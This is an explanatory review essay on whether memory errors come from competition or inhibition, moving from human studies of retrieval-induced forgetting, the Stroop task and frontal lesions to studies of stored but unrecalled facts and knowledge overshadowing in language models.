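In *Rethinking inhibition theory* (2013), Jeroen Raaijmakers and Emőke Jakab defend the textbook view that memories compete for retrieval, and they consider the status of inhibition theory problematic. One difficulty is that the theory doesn't always say which items people should forget. If stronger competitors need more suppressing, suppression should cause more forgetting of words from early in a list, which people tend to remember better. Jakab and Raaijmakers found in 2009 that it did not. Anderson and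 Levy later argued that a strong competitor calls for more inhibition but is also harder to inhibit, so forgetting could rise or fall with strength. That may be true, but allowing both outcomes makes the prediction much harder to refute.

The two also challenged the evidence that forgetting depends on retrieval. In experiments for *Retrieval-induced forgetting without competition* (2012), people retrieved a category's name from one of its members, as in Anderson's reversed task, but unlike Anderson's participants, they forgot the other members.

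#### The context account

Jonker, Seli and MacLeod (2013), in *Putting Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Context*, offer the most developed alternative to suppression. They start from evidence that switching from studying to retrieving changes a person's mental context, and that people remember more when they return to the context in which they learned something. On their account, the cue "fruit" in the standard experiment returns people to the context of the practice session, where they last saw fruits. "Banana" didn't appear in that session, so it is harder to recall. A category that people never practised returns them to the context of the study session, where all its members appeared.

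On this account, forgetting requires a change of context between study and practice, and a test that brings back the practice context. The account also holds that rereading causes no forgetting because it feels like more studying. So Jonker and colleagues predicted that rereading would cause forgetting if they changed the context first. Between study and rereading, 30 people spent a minute imagining their parents' house and sketching its layout. As predicted, they recalled fewer of the words they hadn't reread from the practised categories than of the baseline words. The result was the same when the experiment was repeated with 30 more people, who recalled 54% of those words and 63% of the baseline words.

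Jonker and colleagues then added a few minutes of questions before the test to bring the original study session back to mind. The forgetting disappeared, and in the replication recall was 56% against 57%. A final experiment with 164 people used ordinary retrieval practice and, during the test, played background videos from either the study session or the practice session. The results again supported the context account.

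The inhibition account does not predict forgetting after rereading, because no memories compete during rereading. These experiments are therefore a problem for the claim that forgetting needs a competitive search, but they don't show that inhibition is absent when people do search. The effects were also small for groups of this size, and Buchli, Storm and Bjork (2015) reported in *Explaining retrieval-induced forgetting* that a change of mental context before restudy was not enough to cause forgetting.

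### Which signs have held up

Murayama and colleagues pooled 512 samples of people from 143 papers. They measured forgetting as the gap in recall between the baseline words and the unpractised words from practised categories, divided by the spread of the scores. The average was 0.35, which is small to moderate but very unlikely to be due to chance. It was 0.50, or about 11 percentage points, in experiments that let people recall words in any order, and 0.22, or about 5 points, in those that controlled the order. So perhaps half of the usual effect comes from people recalling the practised words first at the final test.

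The table gives their results for the claimed signs, along with the larger loss for typical words.

| Prediction from inhibition | Samples | Effect size (95% interval) | Borne out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forgetting under an independent cue | 67 | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.24) | Yes, but small |
| No forgetting after rereading | 17 | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.17) | Yes |
| No forgetting after retrieving the category name | 7 | 0.37 (0.04 to 0.71) | No |
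| Forgetting after impossible retrieval practice | 11 | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) | Yes |
| Typical words lose more than unusual ones | 12 | 0.51 (0.35 to 0.68) against 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | Yes |

Forgetting under an independent cue has held up better than Williams and Zacks's failure to find it suggested. The remaining objection is that people given "monkey" may silently think of "fruit" and search with that, which would bring the competition back. In 2013, Weller and colleagues told people to do this, and the forgetting went away. This result counts against the objection, though an instructed strategy may not work like a spontaneous one.

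The evidence that forgetting depends on retrieval is weaker. Rereading doesn't usually cause forgetting, but retrieving the category name does in some laboratories and not in others. Defenders of inhibition can say that finding a category name is sometimes hard enough to involve competition, while opponents can say that retrieving the name strengthens the pair or changes the context more than rereading does. Seven samples are too few to decide between these explanations.

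The evidence that forgetting is independent of strength is inconclusive. Across the 52 samples that controlled the order of recall, a larger gain for the practised words was not associated with more forgetting of the others. The slope was 0.02, compared with 0.16 in samples where people chose their own order. However, the 95% interval around the 0.02 runs from −0.12 to 0.16, so these data don't rule out the same relationship in both sets of samples.

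Some researchers have looked for the same correlation across people within a single experiment. *On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting* (Raaijmakers, 2016) simulated people whose forgetting came entirely from competition, and the simulations were unlikely to give a significant correlation either. Forgetting could therefore come entirely from competition even when such an experiment finds no correlation. Impossible retrieval practice is better evidence, because the practised answer doesn't exist.

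Some evidence is also hard for the context account to explain. In 28 samples, people practised by generating category members they had not studied, and were then tested only on words from the study session. In most of these experiments it was obvious that every answer came from the study session, so people had little reason to search the practice session, but they still showed forgetting (0.29). MacLeod and colleagues had also cited a finding that the effect was gone after 24 hours, as one might expect if people return to their old way of organising the words. But Murayama and colleagues, leaving out studies of connected text, found about as much forgetting after a day or more as on the same day.

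More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Tracking induced forgetting across both strong and weak memory representations* reports more forgetting for items with strong initial memories than for items with middling ones, as inhibition predicts, although strong memories also have more room to weaken. Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, pooled 500 effects from 120 studies of a related task, in which people see a reminder and deliberately try not to think of the memory associated with it. The suppressed memories became harder to recall. But deliberately keeping a memory out of mind is different from having one interfere while trying to recall another, and there are also explanations of this effect that don't involve inhibition.

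Retrieval-induced forgetting is real, and competition at the test causes a good part of it. Simple competition doesn't explain the rest well, mainly the forgetting found with independent cues and after impossible practice. Inhibition is a reasonable explanation for the rest, but it hasn't been established.

### The Stroop task

Competition also arises when a person clearly knows the answer. In the task that John Ridley Stroop published in 1935, people name the ink colour of a word that spells the name of a different colour. Stroop's subjects took about 63 seconds to name 100 colours shown as plain squares and 110 seconds when the colours appeared as conflicting words. Conflicting ink barely slowed reading, raising the time for 100 words from 41 to 43 seconds.

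Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland showed in 1990 that people need not suppress a printed word in order to name its ink colour. They built a small neural network with one pathway from the printed word to the spoken response and another from the ink colour. They trained the word pathway more, since people read far more often than they name colours, and this made its connections stronger. Other units represented the current task. Each pathway responded weakly by default, and switching on its task unit made it more responsive.

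In a simplified version with made-up numbers, each pathway passes on a signal of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is its total input. The default input is −4. The ink colour adds 2 to its pathway, the word adds 3 because its pathway is stronger, and attending to a task adds 4 to that task's pathway.

| Task | Signal from the colour | Signal from the word | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.12 | 0.27 | Word |
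| Name the colour | 0.88 | 0.27 | Colour |
| Read the word | 0.12 | 0.95 | Word |

Without a task, the stronger pathway determines the response. Attention to colour naming reverses the result by raising the colour's signal from 0.12 to 0.88, while the word's signal stays at 0.27. The interference is uneven because a person naming colours has to overcome a word signal about a third as strong as the colour's, while a person reading has to overcome a colour signal only about an eighth as strong as the word's.

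The original model has negative connections, since evidence for "green" also counts against saying "red", but it has no separate part that detects the intruding word and suppresses it. A system can therefore resolve competition very well by supporting the weaker answer, so success at the Stroop task is not evidence of inhibition.

Suppression may still affect the next trial. After naming the ink color of "RED" printed in blue, people are slower than usual to say "red" when they see "GREEN" printed in red. The popular explanation was that they had suppressed "red" on the first trial and it hadn't recovered. MacLeod and colleagues prefer a memory explanation, in which the red ink reminds people of the previous trial, where they had to ignore "red", and resolving that conflict takes time. Either explanation would account for the delay, so we can't tell from the delay alone which is right.

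### When damage or stimulation helps

If a brain process favours a wrong answer or suppresses a right one, damaging it should sometimes improve performance. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues tested this in 2005 with 23 healthy people and 35 patients who had damage to a single area of the frontal lobes. Participants saw false sums in Roman numerals, laid out in matchsticks, and had to correct them by moving one stick. In the hardest kind, such as III = III + III, the solution is to turn the plus sign into a second equals sign, giving III = III = III. Most people never consider this because sums don't normally look that way.

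Of the patients with damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes, 82% solved these problems, compared with 43% of the healthy group. The researchers had predicted this from the theory that this region narrows down the responses a person considers, which makes the result more convincing than an unexpected finding would be. But only some of the 35 patients had damage in this region, so a few people more or less would change the percentages a lot.

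Richard Chi and Allan Snyder reported a similar gain from brain stimulation in 2011. They passed a weak current through the scalps of healthy people, aiming to reduce activity at the front of the left temporal lobe and increase it on the right. About 60% then solved a hard matchstick problem, compared with 20% of people who received sham stimulation. Each group had around 20 people. Because the current targeted both sides, the gain can't be attributed to the loss of a competitor alone. Aihara and colleagues later stimulated only the right side, tested people on verbal problems and found no significant benefit. Because they changed both the stimulation and the task, their result limits how far the original finding extends more than it refutes that finding.

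These studies concern problem solving, where it is hard to identify the competing answer or the source of its support. Experiments on retrieval-induced forgetting have also included patients. If the frontal lobes suppress competing memories, people with poor executive control (the ability to direct their own thinking) should show less of this forgetting. Murayama and colleagues combined results from several such groups, including people with frontal damage, schizophrenia or depression. With the order of recall controlled, the patients showed no forgetting (−0.03), but the healthy comparison groups didn't show a significant amount either (0.22). There were only five samples of each, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

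### Two predictions about removal

Competition and inhibition lead to opposite expectations about the effect of removing something. In the toy case, the target scores 6 and a competitor scores 8. Removing the source of the competitor's support should let the person recall the target, provided they have it in memory. Suppose instead that the competitor would score 10, but a suppressor lowers its score by 5, so the target wins by 6 to 5. Removing the suppressor should return the competitor to 10, and the person should make more intrusions.

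| What is removed | Target before → after | Competitor before → after | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the competitor | 6 → 6 | 8 → 0 | Error becomes a correct answer |
| Suppressor of the competitor | 6 → 6 | 5 → 10 | Correct answer becomes an intrusion |
| Support for the target | 6 → 3 | 5 → 5 | Correct answer becomes an intrusion |

The last row shows that a rise in intrusions doesn't prove that a suppressor existed. In the Stroop model, switching off attention to colour makes the word determine the response, although nothing had been suppressing the word. To distinguish losing a suppressor from losing support for the target, researchers have to measure the two answers separately and see whether the competitor rose or the target fell. An improvement is also ambiguous. Reverberi's patients may have found the unusual solution more easily because they had lost something that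 favoured ordinary sums, or something that suppressed the unusual one.

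## How many factual errors concern facts the model has stored

Competition and inhibition can explain a wrong answer only if the right one is in memory. Researchers can check this for thousands of facts in a language model by testing separately whether each fact is stored, then seeing which of the facts the model gets wrong are stored. Calderon and colleagues did this with 13 models. The strongest had stored nearly all the facts but often failed to produce them.

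### Separate tests for storage and recall

WikiProfile, the question set that Calderon and colleagues built, contains ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. For this fact, two of the ten questions are the storage test described earlier, with the article cut off after "along with bassist".

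Four more questions test recall without the article. Two ask who the bassist is, each in different words, and two *reverse questions* give Paterson's name and ask for the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

Each model answered every question eight times, and it passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model passes either storage question, but as *known* only if it passes all four recall questions. The researchers ran the recall questions with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The results sort facts into five profiles:

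- **Direct recall:** encoded, and known without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** encoded, but known only with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** encoded, but not known even with thinking.
- **Inference without encoding:** not encoded, but known with thinking. The model may have worked the answer out, or the storage test may have missed it.
- **Encoding failure:** neither encoded nor known.

The table calls the third profile "never recalled" because "recall failure" would also cover cases where the model needs thinking to recall the fact.

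| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Never recalled | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73.2% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 66.4% | 13.0% | 18.1% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 1.0% | 6.8% |
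| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 3.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 14.6% | 28.1% | 1.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemma3-27b | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 0.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemma3-12b | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 0.9% | 35.3% |
| Gemma3-4b | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 0.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemma3-1b | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 85.2% |

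The first three columns add up to the share of facts each model encoded, 98% for Gemini-3-Pro and 95% for GPT-5. Without thinking, these two models failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%.

So by this test, the strongest models lack few of the facts tested. GPT-5 had encoded about 88% of the facts that it could not recall without thinking. For Gemma3-1b, the smallest model, the figure was 14%. The tested facts were very probably in the models' training data, since developers usually train on Wikipedia. Models presumably encode a smaller share of the facts that appear in few documents.

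Calderon and colleagues conclude that making models larger improves encoding more than recall. In the Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew, while the share of facts encoded but never recalled rose from 13% to 32%. That share can rise as encoding improves, because a model can only fail to recall what it has encoded. Larger Gemma3 models also recalled more of what they had encoded, with direct recall rising from 6% of encoded facts in the smallest model to 47% in the largest.

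#### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but did not know without thinking, and at most 20% of the facts it had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored, since a model that worked answers out from other facts would not need to have stored the answer itself. However, a model may fail on an encoded fact because it misses just one of the four recall questions, whereas it probably misses several for a fact it never encoded. Part of the difference may therefore be that encoded facts need fewer additional correct answers to count as known.

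With thinking, the models trained to think gave right answers more consistently. More varied answers alone would not explain this, because variety gives a model more chances to produce a right answer without making it right more consistently. The Gemma3 models, which had no such training and were told to reason step by step, produced a right answer at least once on more questions but became less consistent.

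When a model recovers an answer by thinking, the recovery doesn't show what was blocking the answer. Writing down facts about the early days of Oasis could help the model recall the club's name, or it could weaken the support for some other club.

#### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones.

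Reverse questions were also harder for all but one of the models. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. This fits the "reversal curse" that Berglund and colleagues documented, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. In multiple-choice form, though, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions but fail to recall the answer in one.

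But a model could pass the multiple-choice version even if it had learned only the link from the band to its bassist. When "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can start from the band and check whether Bobby Paterson was its bassist. It can't do this with the open question, which doesn't name the band. The multiple-choice results therefore show that the model has stored the fact in some form, but not that it has a link from Paterson to the band that something else is blocking.

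### How the scoring rules add to recall failures

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. They argue that one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, while real knowledge shouldn't depend on the wording or direction of a question. These definitions are reasonable, but comparing the two percentages exaggerates the gap between storage and recall.

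Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the article, and that the questions are independent. It would pass at least one of the two storage questions 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time, and all four recall questions 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. About a third of facts would then look stored but not known, roughly as in GPT-5, even though the recall questions are no harder than the storage questions. The true distortion is smaller because real questions about the same fact aren't independent, and a model that gets one right tends to get the others right.

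The same arithmetic affects the result for rare facts. If the chance of passing each question is 96% for popular facts and 89% for obscure ones, the encoding rate is 99.8% for popular facts and 98.8% for obscure ones, while the rate for passing all four recall questions is 85% and 63%, respectively. A modest difference in difficulty therefore produces a much larger gap in measured recall than in measured storage. Obscure facts are clearly harder for Gemini-3-Pro, but the scoring rules alone could account for much of the difference in size between the two gaps.

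The estimate also depends on whether reverse questions are included, because the storage test checks each fact only in the order the article gives it. GPT-5 failed at least one of the four recall questions for about 35% of the facts it had encoded, but only 17% when just the direct questions are counted. About half of its apparent recall failures therefore come from reverse questions alone, and some of those may reflect a link the model never learned. The remaining 17% is harder to explain this way, although missing either of the two direct phrasings still counted as a failure.

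Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in success between wordings close to the article and more natural ones. This rules out one wording being harder overall, but a model could still pass one wording for some facts and the other wording for others, which would lower the number of facts counted as known. They also tried stricter pass marks, up to 99% correct answers, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. But the researchers applied the same pass mark to storage and recall, so this doesn't remove the imbalance between "any" and "all".

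Models could also infer some answers from the article text, which averages 116 words, and this could inflate the share of facts counted as encoded. Given the same text, the smallest Gemma3 model encoded only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can rarely infer the answer from it. A stronger model could infer more, but it's hard to see how any model could deduce a bassist's name from the names of the other band members.

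The more important limitation for interference is that the article is a very strong cue. It could help the model recall an answer it can't produce from the question alone, or it could favour the right answer over a rival that the question alone brings up.

### Supplying the first token

Sok and colleagues used a much smaller cue in experiments from October 2026. They asked 16 open-weight models questions from three sets of English trivia and web-search questions. They then asked each question again with the first token of the correct answer placed at the start of the response, a method they call First-Token Cueing. Their main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

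The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of errors, depending on the model. The share was between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest models, and it did not shrink in the largest ones, which have 70 and 72 billion parameters. The cue also turned some right answers into wrong ones, 4% of them in Llama-3.1 70B and 37% in Gemma-3 270M, but every model got more answers right overall.

Starting the response with some other text did not help:

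- A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 23 percentage points on average.
- A plausible but wrong first token, the one the model itself rated most likely apart from the correct one, lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points in two Llama models.
- A generic opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed accuracy by less than one point on each question set in Llama-3.1 8B.

These controls show that the cue has to match the answer. But a model that was only guessing from the cue would show the same pattern, because a wrong first token usually rules out the right answer.

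Sok and colleagues made a more informative comparison on questions where the correct start was not among the model's own likely first tokens. They compared the cue with the best result the model could get by trying each of its own candidates. The cue was 8 points better when the start belonged to a single answer in the question set, and 10 to 16 points better when 2 to 20 answers shared it. If the cue helped by giving the answer away, it should help most when only one answer begins that way, so this result counts against the simplest form of the guessing explanation. However, even a shared start rules out most wrong answers.

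#### Where the correct token ranked

The cue worked better when the model already rated the correct first token highly. The table gives averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the correct first token before the cue | Share of errors | Errors the cue corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Above 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

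In the top row, the model had already started correctly and then gone wrong, so the cue gave it nothing new. In the next row, the correct start ranked behind at most four others. Interference is easiest to imagine here, but a model choosing between a few plausible guesses would also rank the correct start highly. When the correct start ranked below 1,000th, one strong competitor can't fully explain the error, since at least a thousand tokens ranked above it. The cue still corrected 30% of these errors, presumably because the model had weak access to some of the facts and guessed others correctly.

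Forcing the first token also removes every answer that begins differently. In the toy case, this would be like adding support to the target while excluding the competitor and most of the background answers. Any of these changes could correct the answer, so a correction doesn't show that the competitor caused the error.

#### Separating recognition from a hint

The crossed-cue control described earlier deals with guessing more directly. It pairs questions and gives each one the first token of its own answer and, separately, the first token of the other's answer. Each token therefore serves once as a correct cue and once as a wrong one, which cancels the effect of tokens that nearly always continue the same way, such as "Leon" followed by "ardo". Sok and colleagues used only questions where the correct start was outside the model's likely candidates, because a hint can help most there. In the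 main comparison, the model had assigned one start at most about 2.7 times the probability of the other.

Whether the model changed its answer was a weak signal, since Llama-3.1 8B changed 74% of its answers after a correct start and 78% after a wrong one. But the four models tested continued more confidently after the correct start than after the wrong one in 60% to 67% of questions.

If a model always continued the correct start more confidently when it had stored the answer, and was equally likely to prefer either start when it hadn't, a preference of 60% would mean that it had stored 20% of the answers, and 67% would mean about a third. Real recognition is less clear-cut, so these figures are not estimates of how much a model has stored, but they suggest that the effect is modest.

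Partial knowledge could also produce the preference. A model that has stored only that the answer is a large European city will favour some continuations over others. Sok and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1 8B by matching answers more narrowly, for example city with city instead of place with place. When they scored the two questions in each pair together, the model favoured the correct starts in 69% of pairs, compared with 72% under the broader matching. So the type of answer explains little of the preference, though subtler kinds of partial knowledge could still contribute.

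The models also had trouble finding the correct start on their own. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B continue from each of the 36 letters and digits, and looked at the questions on which its own first character had been wrong. The correct character led to a more confident continuation than the typical alternative on 83% of these questions, but to a more confident one than the model's own wrong choice on only 40%.

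This looks like competition, since the model distinguishes the correct start from most others and still tends to favour one wrong answer. But the comparison starts from questions the model got wrong, so the wrong answer is bound to look strong. The experiment also doesn't identify anything in the question that supports the wrong answer, which could come from a learned association or just be the model's best guess.

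Sok and colleagues offer separate evidence that the model had stored many of the answers. They had it reason through each question 16 times and counted the answer as encoded if any attempt was right, so one lucky guess would be enough. By that measure, Llama-3.1 8B had encoded the answers to 59% of the questions it got wrong. The cue corrected 60% of those errors, compared with 27% of the rest. Sok and colleagues attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues, but WikiProfile's storage test is stricter because it allows no reasoning and requires a majority of right answers.

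### Reading answers from inside the network

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal values can identify a right answer that the model doesn't give. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right answer if it wasn't among them.

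They measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks these candidates:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

The researchers calculated K from the model's outputs, such as the probability it assigns to producing an answer, or to replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They also calculated K from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal values. If the probe's K is higher than the best K from the outputs, they say the model has *hidden knowledge*.

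One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking answers by the model's probability of producing them put three of the eight pairs in the correct order, because "Volvo" was more probable than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" was not more probable than any of them. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

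Averaged over the three models, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best outward score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama judged answers well when asked whether they were true. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers gave a smaller gain, raising accuracy from 21% to 24%. Accuracy reached 32% when the correct answer was always included among the candidates, so the probe would often have selected the correct answer if the model had generated it.

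#### Whether the probe supplies the answer

A probe is trained, so it may learn to solve the task instead of reading out a solution the model already has. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the usual check, which Hewitt and Liang introduced. Researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the original probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what the model represents. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives the same warning about probes meant to detect truth.

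*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends a further baseline, a classifier that sees only features of the question's text, such as its length, subject and keywords. On this view, a probe's accuracy is evidence about the model only to the extent that it exceeds the classifier's.

Gekhman and colleagues avoid part of the problem by testing their probe on questions it wasn't trained on, so it can't have memorised that Volvo makes the B58. The probe also has to rank different answers to the same question, so it can't rely on features of the question alone.

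The probe could still have learned a shortcut from the answers. Product names often include the maker's name, so training on other questions about manufacturers might have taught the probe to favour answers that repeat a word from the question. That rule would put "Volvo" above "BMW" even if the model had stored nothing about the bus. The rule would be much less useful for questions about authors, and the probe also did better on those, so it can't explain the whole result. A baseline given the text of both the question and the answers would show how much such shortcuts contribute.

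A failed probe is hard to interpret too. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten models' internal values separate true statements from false ones. The separation was nearly perfect for simple, ordinary sentences, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. It got worse when the researchers added typos, changed the word order or translated the sentences, and it worsened more when the text was less like the model's likely training data.

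Earlier studies had trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another, so a failure could have come from the probe rather than the model. Haller and colleagues trained and tested on the altered sentences each time. They conclude that the model's representation of truth depends on wording. If so, a probe may miss a stored fact because of how the test sentence is worded.

### Recall failure without a known competitor

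All these methods can provide evidence that a model has stored an answer it failed to give, but none tests whether a competing association caused the failure. Gekhman and colleagues come closest with the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine, which makes "BMW" an obvious competitor. But they present it as a case of hidden knowledge and don't test whether the shared name caused the error. One could test this by asking Gemma who makes other Volvo buses that are equally obscure but don't share a name with a BMW engine. If Gemma named the right maker for those and failed only on the B58, interference would be a good explanation. If it failed on those as well, the B58 may simply have been too obscure.

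WikiProfile's responses could provide a first clue about interference, because they include eight answers to every question, enough to show whether a model's wrong answers vary or are nearly always the same. Repetition alone wouldn't show interference, because a model that hasn't stored the fact may also keep giving one popular guess.

If WikiProfile's storage test is accurate, interference could explain at most 88% of the cases where GPT-5 did not know a fact without thinking. It might explain none of them, because weak access could have caused all the failures within that 88%.

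## How common associations displace rarer facts and instructions

Some researchers start from the competing association rather than from answers that a model fails to give. They train a model on one association more often than another, write questions in which a familiar association suggests the wrong answer, or give a familiar word a new meaning and test whether the old meaning still affects the model.

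### Knowledge overshadowing

When asked to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a version of Alibaba's model Qwen gave Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, call this kind of error *knowledge overshadowing*. The model answers as if part of the question, in this case the word "African", were missing.

Their definition of overshadowing starts from two sets of true statements that share some words, called the *shared context*. In this example, the shared context is roughly "famous researcher in machine learning". The *dominant fact* pairs this context with one distinguishing phrase and one answer, while the *rarer fact* pairs it with a different phrase and a different answer. Overshadowing occurs when the model reads the context with the rarer phrase but gives the dominant answer. Because this error combines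 two true statements into a false one, even a model trained only on true statements can make it.

Zhang and colleagues measure overshadowing with a relative rate:

R = P(dominant answer, given the rarer phrase) / P(dominant answer, given the dominant phrase)

The denominator adjusts for how well a model has learned the dominant fact. If a model gives the dominant answer to 90% of the dominant questions and 45% of the rarer ones, R is 50%.

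They propose that R rises with the logarithm of three quantities. Relative popularity, P, is the number of training statements of the dominant fact divided by the number for the rarer one. Relative length, L, is the length of the context and the distinguishing phrase together, divided by the length of the phrase. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, and only "singer" separates it from a question about famous North Koreans in general, so L is 7. (One model's answer was Kim Jong Un.) The third quantity is the model's size. For popularity, the law is

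R = α log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data, and the other two have the same form. Each doubling of popularity should therefore add the same number of percentage points to the error rate.

To test this, the researchers trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on statements made of random tokens, so that nothing in them resembled real knowledge. They varied the popularity ratio from 2:1 to 100:1 and the length ratio from 1:1 to 100:1, one at a time. They then used the fitted lines to predict errors in models fine-tuned on sentences about invented events, and the predictions were off by an average of 8% of the observed rate.

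The rate can't keep rising in a straight line because it has a natural ceiling. It flattens in an earlier set of runs on random tokens, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Pythia is a family of open models that differ mainly in size.

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
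| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

For the smallest model, each doubling of popularity added about 21 points between 10:1 and 25:1, 18 points between 25:1 and 50:1, and 3 points above 50:1. The law describes the middle of the range reasonably well.

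The rate rises with popularity in every row, but much less regularly with model size. Averaged over the four ratios, it was 77% for the smallest Pythia model and 82% for the largest, which has nearly 18 times as many parameters. The three models in between were all at 78% or 79%. The 7-billion-parameter models averaged about 90%, but they come from other families and differ in more than size.

It is risky to apply the size law to ordinary use because larger models also recall more. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked almost 9,000 references against databases. The quality of the references improved with the model's size and the amount of published work on the topic. In 16 models of known size, these two variables explained 60% of the variation in quality. The size law can still be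 true, since a larger model may store more rare facts and still give the dominant answer more readily when it fails. But these results mean that overshadowing doesn't make larger models less accurate overall.

#### Whether the rarer answer was there

The relative rate doesn't distinguish interference from ignorance. A model that never learned the rarer fact would also give the dominant answer, because the shared context supports it. In one of the 2024 examples, the open model OLMo was asked for outstanding female AI scientists and named Fei-Fei Li, but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. Zhang and colleagues searched its training data and counted 431 mentions for the male version of the description and none for the female one. If that count is right, the model had learned hardly any rarer fact that the common association could overshadow. But the mention of Fei-Fei Li suggests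 that the search missed other ways of expressing the fact.

CoDA, Zhang and colleagues' method of choosing answers, provides better evidence. It runs the model on the question with and without the neglected word and favours answers that the word makes more likely. For example, the model might give Bengio a probability of 40% and some African researcher 4% when the question includes "African", but 50% and 1% when it doesn't. The word multiplies Bengio's probability by 0.8 and the other researcher's by 4, so CoDA picks the other researcher.

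On questions made of random tokens, CoDA raised accuracy from 21% to 47% in a Llama-2 model and from 22% to 50% in a Mistral model, with no further training. A model can't guess a random token from general knowledge, so these models had almost certainly stored the answers that CoDA recovered. The errors that CoDA corrected meet most of the conditions for interference, because the experimenters chose the competitor and reducing its support brought back a stored answer. The models still got about half of the questions wrong, and they may not have learned the answers to those questions.

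#### How overshadowing develops in training

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked overshadowing during training. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random-token facts and tested them on 500 dominant and 500 rarer questions after each pass through the data. The relative rate often rose to nearly 100% early in training and then fell to 0%.

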